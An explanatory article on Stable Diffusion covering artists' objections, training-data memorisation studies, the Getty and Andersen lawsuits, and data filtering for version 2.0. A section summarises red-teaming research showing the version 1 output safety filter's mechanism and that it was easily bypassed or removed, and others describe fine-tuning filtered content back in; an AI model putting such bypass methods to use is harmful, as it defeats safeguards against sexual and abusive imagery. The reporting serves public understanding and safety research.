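In mid-December artists on ArtStation, a portfolio site for people who work in games and film, filled its front page with copies of a protest image showing the letters "AI" with a red line through them. They objected to AI-generated pictures appearing beside their own work and to the use of their portfolios for training. ArtStation responded with a "NoAI" tag, which artists had to add themselves.

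None of these opt-out schemes could remove a picture's influence from weights that people had already downloaded, and a tag worked only if the scraper's operator chose to respect it. Opting out would not have helped Mengert, because the person who trained a model on her work needed only 32 pictures and a browser. Many artists also objected on principle, because they thought developers should ask permission first and artists should not have to search five billion links to refuse.

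### Two bytes per image

Defenders of the model often pointed to its small file size. In December, Willison (2022) quoted one who wrote that a file of 4.2 GiB was no "heist" of all the art online, and called it a summary of what people know about art.

The arithmetic is simple. A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, so for the 2.3 billion images of the first training stage:

4.2 × 2³⁰ bytes ÷ 2.3 billion images ≈ 2 bytes per image

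Stable Diffusion's model file has room for less than one uncompressed colour pixel, or three bytes, per training image. Some researchers put the number of training images at only 160 million, which would allow 28 bytes each, or about nine pixels. No compression method could store even rough copies of all the training images in the file.

But two bytes per image is an average, and the model could store more about some images than others. A compressed picture of 512 × 512 pixels might take 50 kilobytes, so a thousand of them would fill about 1 percent of the file. The file is too small to hold a copy of every image, but it could hold copies of some, and researchers had to test by experiment whether it did.

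In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (December 2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion copies its training images. They drew 9,000 random captions from the set of 12 million images that Baio and Willison had made searchable, and used them as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A program then looked for the closest match to each output in the same set. They counted an output as a copy if it contained an object or background that appeared identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as cropping. They did not count similarity of style, because it is subjective and the law does not usually treat it as infringement.

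About 170 of the 9,000 outputs, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5 on the study's similarity scale, and these included a good deal of copying, often partial. When a prompt included the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the outputs showed one particular sofa from the training data. Yet none of the 9,000 outputs matched the picture whose caption was used as its prompt.

The true rate could be higher than 1.88 percent, because Somepalli and colleagues searched less than 0.6 percent of the training data and must have missed copies of other images. It could also be lower, because not every output above the threshold was a copy, and because the prompts were captions from the training data, which are more likely than ordinary prompts to contain phrases that the model associates with one picture.

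In January 2023, Carlini and colleagues searched for copies of whole training images in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data, because duplicates are far more likely to be memorised, and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. Different random noise normally produces different pictures, so if many of the 500 were nearly the same, the model had probably memorised an image. The researchers then compared those outputs with the original. This automatic method found 94 training images, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. Over half were photographs of a recognisable person, and many of the others were products, logos or posters.

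Researchers got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about 0.03 percent of the training pictures they tried, after 175 million attempts aimed at the pictures it was most likely to reproduce. The chance was probably tiny for an illustrator's drawing that appeared in the data once or twice, but it was much higher for a famous film poster.

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion training images were near duplicates of others. Somepalli and colleagues found that a typical training image had 11.6 copies, while the training images that generated pictures matched most closely had 34.1 on average. Duplication is not the only cause of copying, because models they trained on only 300 pictures copied heavily, even though these small sets were unlikely to contain duplicates. Copying seems to depend on how many times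 an image is used during training and how few other images are in the training set. This suggests that a model fine-tuned on 32 illustrations is more likely to reproduce its training pictures than the original Stable Diffusion is.

Later research has refined these results without overturning them. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) worked with 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to have memorised, a tiny fraction of LAION-5B, and ten that Midjourney version 6 appeared to have memorised. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods needed information from outside the model, such as the original captions or a searchable training set. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the technical experts in that London lawsuit agreed in 2025 that Stable Diffusion can produce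 images "nearly identical" to training images, and that its weights do not directly store the pixels of billions of pictures.

Stability AI's staff knew of the problem early. The judgment quotes an email of 8 February 2023 in which one of them wrote that the company was finding every model in development unfit for release because of issues including "replicating logos, copyrighted artworks".

### Getty Images in London

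Getty Images brought that London lawsuit. It licenses pictures to newspapers and advertisers, and it watermarks the free previews on its website. Stability AI admitted for the purposes of the case that the English-language part of LAION's list contained about 12.3 million Getty items. In an internal chat on 7 June 2022, more than two months before the release, Mostaque and others discussed removing watermarks from the dataset. They expected people to complain that "this model was trained on our copyrighted data and we were not compensated".

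Getty dropped its most important claims against Stability AI near the end of the trial. It withdrew the claim over training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and British copyright does not cover copying done elsewhere. It also dropped its claim over the model's outputs, since Stability AI had blocked the prompts in question. The court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful.

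Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the weights. British law forbids people in business from importing or distributing an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy, even if they contained no photographs, because making them required copying its photographs. Stability AI replied that an article has to be a physical object and that an infringing copy has to be a copy of the copyrighted work.

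The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible but rejected the rest of its argument. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data, but she found that the weights had never held a copy, even briefly. Exposure to the photographs during training had changed the weights, leaving a record of patterns. Copying during that process made no difference.

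This finding is narrow because Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs, and nobody showed that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of them. A claimant whose image was among Carlini's 109 would have a better argument that the weights hold a copy, although Smith's general statements about the model would count against that argument.

Smith also said that if the weights had been an infringing copy, downloading them to a British computer would have been importation. There may have been millions of such downloads. Using Stability AI's website would not have been importation, because the model ran on servers abroad. On this view, an open release exposes a developer to a copyright claim that it could avoid by keeping the model on its own machines. However, the court held that Stability AI was not responsible for the release of the first versions through the Munich researchers'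 own pages.

Getty did win part of its trade mark claim. Stable Diffusion was trained on so many watermarked photographs that it sometimes reproduced the watermark, usually garbled. Smith found infringement where Getty's iStock marks appeared in images generated with version 1 through Stability AI's own services. She found the same for a Getty mark on a picture of a Japanese temple garden from version 2.1. She called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", since they rested on a few examples and there was no evidence of how often users had seen such marks.

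In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" and refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. In the same ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she required the High Court's order to state that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Even if Getty wins, the appeal will not settle whether training was lawful, a point made in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

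### Andersen and EVOX in California

American courts are more likely to decide whether training was lawful. In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in a federal court in California. They later added Runway as a defendant, and more artists, including Rutkowski, joined the suit. The plaintiffs hope to represent a class of artists whose work went into the training data.

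Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original complaint in October 2023. In August 2024 he allowed the main claims in a revised version to proceed, including the claims that the companies had copied the artists' works and that the model itself contains copies. At that stage he had to decide only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In one allegation, the artists quoted Mostaque's statement that Stability AI had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This is impossible given the file sizes, but the statement conflicted with the company's defence that the file contained no images.

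Orrick dismissed other claims, including one that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright notices. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the case is proceeding on copyright claims against all four defendants and on claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark law. The Lanham Act claims come closest to the complaint about style, because Midjourney had published a list of thousands of artists whose styles its generator could imitate. The plaintiffs argue that the list falsely implied their endorsement. A win on these claims would protect artists' names in advertising but would not stop users from imitating their work.

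On 28 September 2026 Orrick moved the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, over Stability AI's opposition. At that hearing he will consider whether the artists may sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. A February order had already moved the hearing from November 2026 to February 2027. Orrick does not expect to allow further delays, but the case has no trial date nearly four years after the artists sued.

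The day after Orrick's order, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from Westlaw, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. The decision helps the artists somewhat, since it shows that training without permission can infringe copyright. But the court stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross had also used the material to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and Orrick's court may have to decide whether Stable Diffusion competes with the illustrators whose work it was trained on.

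EVOX Productions, which photographs cars for the motor trade, sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face in July 2026. It says LAION's lists included about 104,000 of its pictures. In October the first three companies asked the court to dismiss the case (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). Stability AI argues that training was fair use and that EVOX, in its complaint about outputs, is trying to claim a "look" made up of white backgrounds, a certain camera height and certain lighting. It adds that EVOX sued too late, because the time limit is three years and the model and the lists had been public since 2022. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027. If the court accepts the argument about time, other photographers and illustrators will find it hard to bring new suits over the 2022 training, although a class action such as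 Andersen's can pause the time limit for people it would cover.

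## Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the filtering of training data

Before training Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released on 24 November 2022, Stability AI removed images that a classifier judged likely to contain nudity or pornography. The first version had been trained on such images and relied on a separate program to block sexual pictures after the model had generated them. The new filtering did not target the images that artists were complaining about.

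### The output filter in version 1

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how that program judged a picture. It used CLIP's image half f and text half g. The developers had run 17 descriptions of unwanted content through g and stored the results. The filter compared every finished image x with each description c and blacked the image out if, for any one,

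f(x) · g(c) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(c)‖) > t

The left side is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. Each concept had its own threshold t. Three more concepts stood for depictions of children, and if an image was close to one of these, the thresholds for the other 17 were lower.

In October 2022 the researchers reported that the filter covered sexual content but not violence, and that people could easily bypass it. It also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter rejected 8 of 15 results, but it rejected none when they replaced him with Joe Biden. The developers had published the 17 concepts only as numbers, to spare users the explicit words, so a company building an app on the model could not readily see what the filter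 checked for.

A better list of concepts would have fixed some of this, but people who did not want a filter could still have left it out, because the check was a separate step on their own computers. Rando and colleagues concluded that cleaning the training data would probably prevent much more misuse than any output filter.

### The dispute over version 1.5

On 20 October 2022 Runway, the company where Patrick Esser worked, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, julien-c wrote on Hugging Face's behalf that Stability AI had called the upload a leak of its intellectual property. julien-c asked both companies to explain themselves in the thread.

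Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that version 1.5 continued the latent diffusion research that Runway had helped to create and publish, that the model had been released under an open licence, and that nobody had breached any rights. He also thanked Stability AI, which had paid for the training, for "the compute donation to retrain the original model", wording that played down the company's role. Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request and Hugging Face closed the thread.

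In a blog post that week, Daniel Jeffries, Stability AI's chief information officer, wrote that the company had held back version 1.5 because regulators and the public had told it to do more to keep people from using the model for illegal purposes or to hurt others. Anna Eshoo had sent her letter to the White House a month earlier, and one user in the Hugging Face thread blamed her for the whole affair.

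Another user there predicted that restricting later versions would only lead fewer people to upgrade, since they already had version 1.4, and argued that it made more sense to detect and prosecute illegal uses. Five weeks later Stability AI released such a restricted version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

### Filtering the data for version 2.0

LAION's NSFW detector estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an image is unsafe. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company ran LAION-5B's images through this detector and dropped those that scored above 0.1. It also dropped images that scored below 4.5 for attractiveness.

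Stability AI then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining images, for 550,000 steps at 256 × 256 pixels and 850,000 at 512 × 512. Each step used 2,048 images, so the model processed about 2.9 billion, counting repeats. The model card lists 200,000 processor-hours of computation, though under a heading that still refers to version 1. At the $4 an hour Emad Mostaque had quoted for the first version, that would cost $800,000.

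The company trained a new model from scratch because version 1 had already learned to depict nudity. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque said that removing something from a trained model is difficult and adding it is much easier. Users could leave out the output filter because it was a separate program, but they could not do the same with the filtering of the training data.

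When a training-data filter wrongly rejects an image, the model never sees it, whereas a mistake by an output filter loses the user only one picture. A threshold of 0.1 guarantees many wrong rejections. If the detector's scores are accurate, four in five images that score 0.2 are harmless, and this threshold discards them all. Many of the discarded images were ordinary pictures of people, presumably because a portrait resembles a nude more than a picture of a building does. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was good at buildings, interiors and wildlife, but users had to work harder to get a good picture of a person.

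Version 2.1 followed on 7 December. Stability AI made it by training version 2.0 further, first with the same threshold and then with a threshold of 0.98. The company said the looser filter still removed adult content and made fewer mistakes. The second claim is surely right, but the first can hold only for images that the detector rated almost certain to be unsafe, since an image rated 95 percent likely to be unsafe now stayed in the training data.

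### Children and sexual content

Mostaque explained on Stable Diffusion's Discord server why the training data was filtered. He argued that an open model must not be able to depict both children and sex, because users can combine the two, so the choice was to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw". By this argument, removing illegal images from the training data is not enough, because an image generator can combine things that appeared only separately in its training images, as it does when it draws an astronaut on a horse.

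Stability AI chose to remove the sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examined the other option, removing pictures of children, and used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the illegal images. The best of more than 20 automatic methods found only 94 percent of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a set of billions. The filtered models also got worse at related subjects, such as playgrounds. The researchers concluded that filtering out children gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own machines and none when it publishes the weights, because fine-tuning can bring the concept back even if the filter catches every picture.

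Sexual content is difficult to remove because people disagree about what counts. A picture of a person under 18 is easier to define. Stability AI's filter also did not catch everything. Creţu and colleagues cite later work in which the version 2 models still produced sexually explicit images.

### The new text encoder

Users also found that including "Greg Rutkowski" in a prompt no longer produced dragons in his style, and many assumed that Stability AI had removed his paintings from the training data. "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," Mostaque said, according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022).

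The cause was a change of text encoder, unrelated to the filter. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data with Stability AI's support. OpenAI had never published the images it used to train CLIP. Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not.

If a text encoder was trained on many paintings paired with an artist's name, its numerical representation of that name already contains much information about the style, and the denoiser has little left to learn. The denoiser gets much less information from the encoder if the name was rare in the encoder's training data. Rutkowski's pictures could therefore remain in the training data while his name lost most of its effect.

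The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* claims instead that Stability AI deleted famous modern artists' names from the captions. It offers no evidence for this, and the model card mentions no such step. The article also claims that every artist's name had stopped working in prompts, but Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, passed on a prompt for a cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dalí that worked very well.

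That prompt relied on a negative prompt, a second description of what the picture should not contain (here "trees, green"). The program puts it where the blank caption used to go in classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε̂(negative) + s · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(negative))

Each step now pushes the image towards the wanted description and away from the unwanted one. This worked better in version 2.0 than the old trick of adding a famous name did.

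It is unclear whether Stability AI also hoped to avoid lawsuits. The Verge asked Mostaque, who did not answer. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, thought it reasonable to assume so. The company had another good reason to switch to a public dataset, because it could then see what its encoder had learned and later let artists opt out. The switch did not prevent legal action, and three artists sued within two months.

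### The users' objections

Complaints about version 2.0 were more prominent than praise. One user wrote on Reddit, "They have nerfed the model," and many agreed. Some praised the new version for following prompts more closely and for a new feature that redrew a picture while keeping its depth.

A Reddit user called the filter censorship and said the end user should decide whether to make sexual pictures. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a group that made sexual images with the model, said that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. The group planned to raise money for its own unrestricted models.

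Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the content back in, comparing the model to a pizza base to which everyone could add their own toppings. He also said that none of his critics had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that could generate images of both children and pornography. That is a good answer to anyone who wanted everything left in, but it is less satisfying for a painter of adult nudes, who lost that content because of what other people might make.

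A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that open developers were at a disadvantage. Midjourney, a closed image generator, can screen its users' prompts, so it can train on nudes and learn anatomy from them. An open developer can't screen prompts once people have downloaded the model, so it has to cut the training data, which makes its pictures worse. It also faces the most political pressure, because nobody can recall its model. The reader therefore expected closed companies to win the market, and doubted that anyone but a company could pay for the fine-tuning that Mostaque recommended. The reader was too pessimistic about the cost, since hobbyists were already fine-tuning the model at home, but teaching it to draw a particular dog is a smaller job than restoring everything the filter had removed.

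Other users told the angry ones to calm down. Somebody would soon add the nudes back, they said, and the old versions still worked.

Mostaque argued both that the filter protected children and that anyone who missed the removed content could easily restore it. The second argument reassured users but weakened the first. The filter could still deter people who would type a prompt but would not collect pictures and train a model. The value of that deterrent depended on whether they had an easier alternative, and version 1.5 was free to download.

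### What users did instead

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts fine-tuned models on Civitai by the version of Stable Diffusion they came from. Two of the researchers, Casper and Yew, criticised the original release in 2022. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

| Base model | Models tagged NSFW | NSFW models per other model | Other models |
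|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| Versions 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images showed a similar pattern, with at least 179,345 results for versions 1.x and 128 for versions 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues call this a notable success for data filtering, but acknowledge that changes in the models or in users' tastes may have contributed.

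Versions 1.x had about 200 times as many NSFW models as versions 2.x, but also about 80 times as many other models. The last column therefore suggests that most of the NSFW gap exists because people hardly used versions 2.x for anything. The filter may well have caused this by making pictures of people worse and driving away users who wanted nudes, but the new encoder had also broken prompts that users liked. Either way, the user in the Hugging Face thread was right that people who wanted sexual images would keep making them with the older models.

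The 186 models show that users could put sexual content back into versions 2.x. Few had reason to bother.

Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI resumed training on sexual images with SDXL, its next major model. SDXL's technical report does not cover this, so they infer it from how people used the model. The inference is plausible but not strong, because a count of fine-tuned models partly reflects what users added themselves.

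### Fine-tuning a filtered model

Version 2.0 changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of filtering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *No Safe Dose* (2026). They trained the same image generator several times on datasets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, which included violence and weapons as well as nudity. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to draw out unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the results. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux.

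When 9.6 percent of the training images were unsafe, 26.4 percent of the model's pictures were unsafe. With no unsafe training images, the figure fell to 16.6 percent. Even with the researchers' strictest filter, which kept an image only if four different classifiers passed it, the figure was 13.6 percent. They suspect that the model assembles unsafe pictures from harmless parts, much as Mostaque feared. On the harmless prompts, about 1 percent of every model's pictures were unsafe, regardless of how its training data had been filtered.

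Two of the study's results support Stability AI's approach. Nudity and sexual content depended more on the training images than any other category, while hate and self-harm showed no clear link. Filtering also did not measurably reduce image quality. But the study's filter removed only 1.2 percent of the images, and nothing suggests that a threshold as strict as version 2.0's would have as little effect on quality.

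The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive photographs that the four classifiers had all rated safe. The cleanest model's share of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. Its lead over the model with the most unsafe training images shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9, although nobody was trying to undo the filter. Friedrich and colleagues think the extra training made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic in general, including the unsafe ones.

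Filtering has been harder to undo in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on text without material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material. This may be because a few dozen pictures show most of what a body looks like, whereas expertise in virology is spread across a great many documents.

### Abuse material in LAION-5B

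In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 links it matched to known or suspected material.

Mostaque had worried that a model might combine two kinds of content that were each legal to train on. Thiel's finding meant that the first versions might have learned from images of actual abuse. Kamachee and colleagues treat this as certain, but nobody has established how many of these images Stability AI downloaded and used. The strict filter for version 2.0 would presumably have removed most of them.

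Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless somebody had added safeguards. Runway deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, nearly two years after Stability AI had requested its removal, but did not publicly cite the Stanford finding as its reason. Models whose developers never filtered the training data remain easy to find, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Version 1.5 is one of them, because users who had kept copies soon put it back on Hugging Face under a different account.
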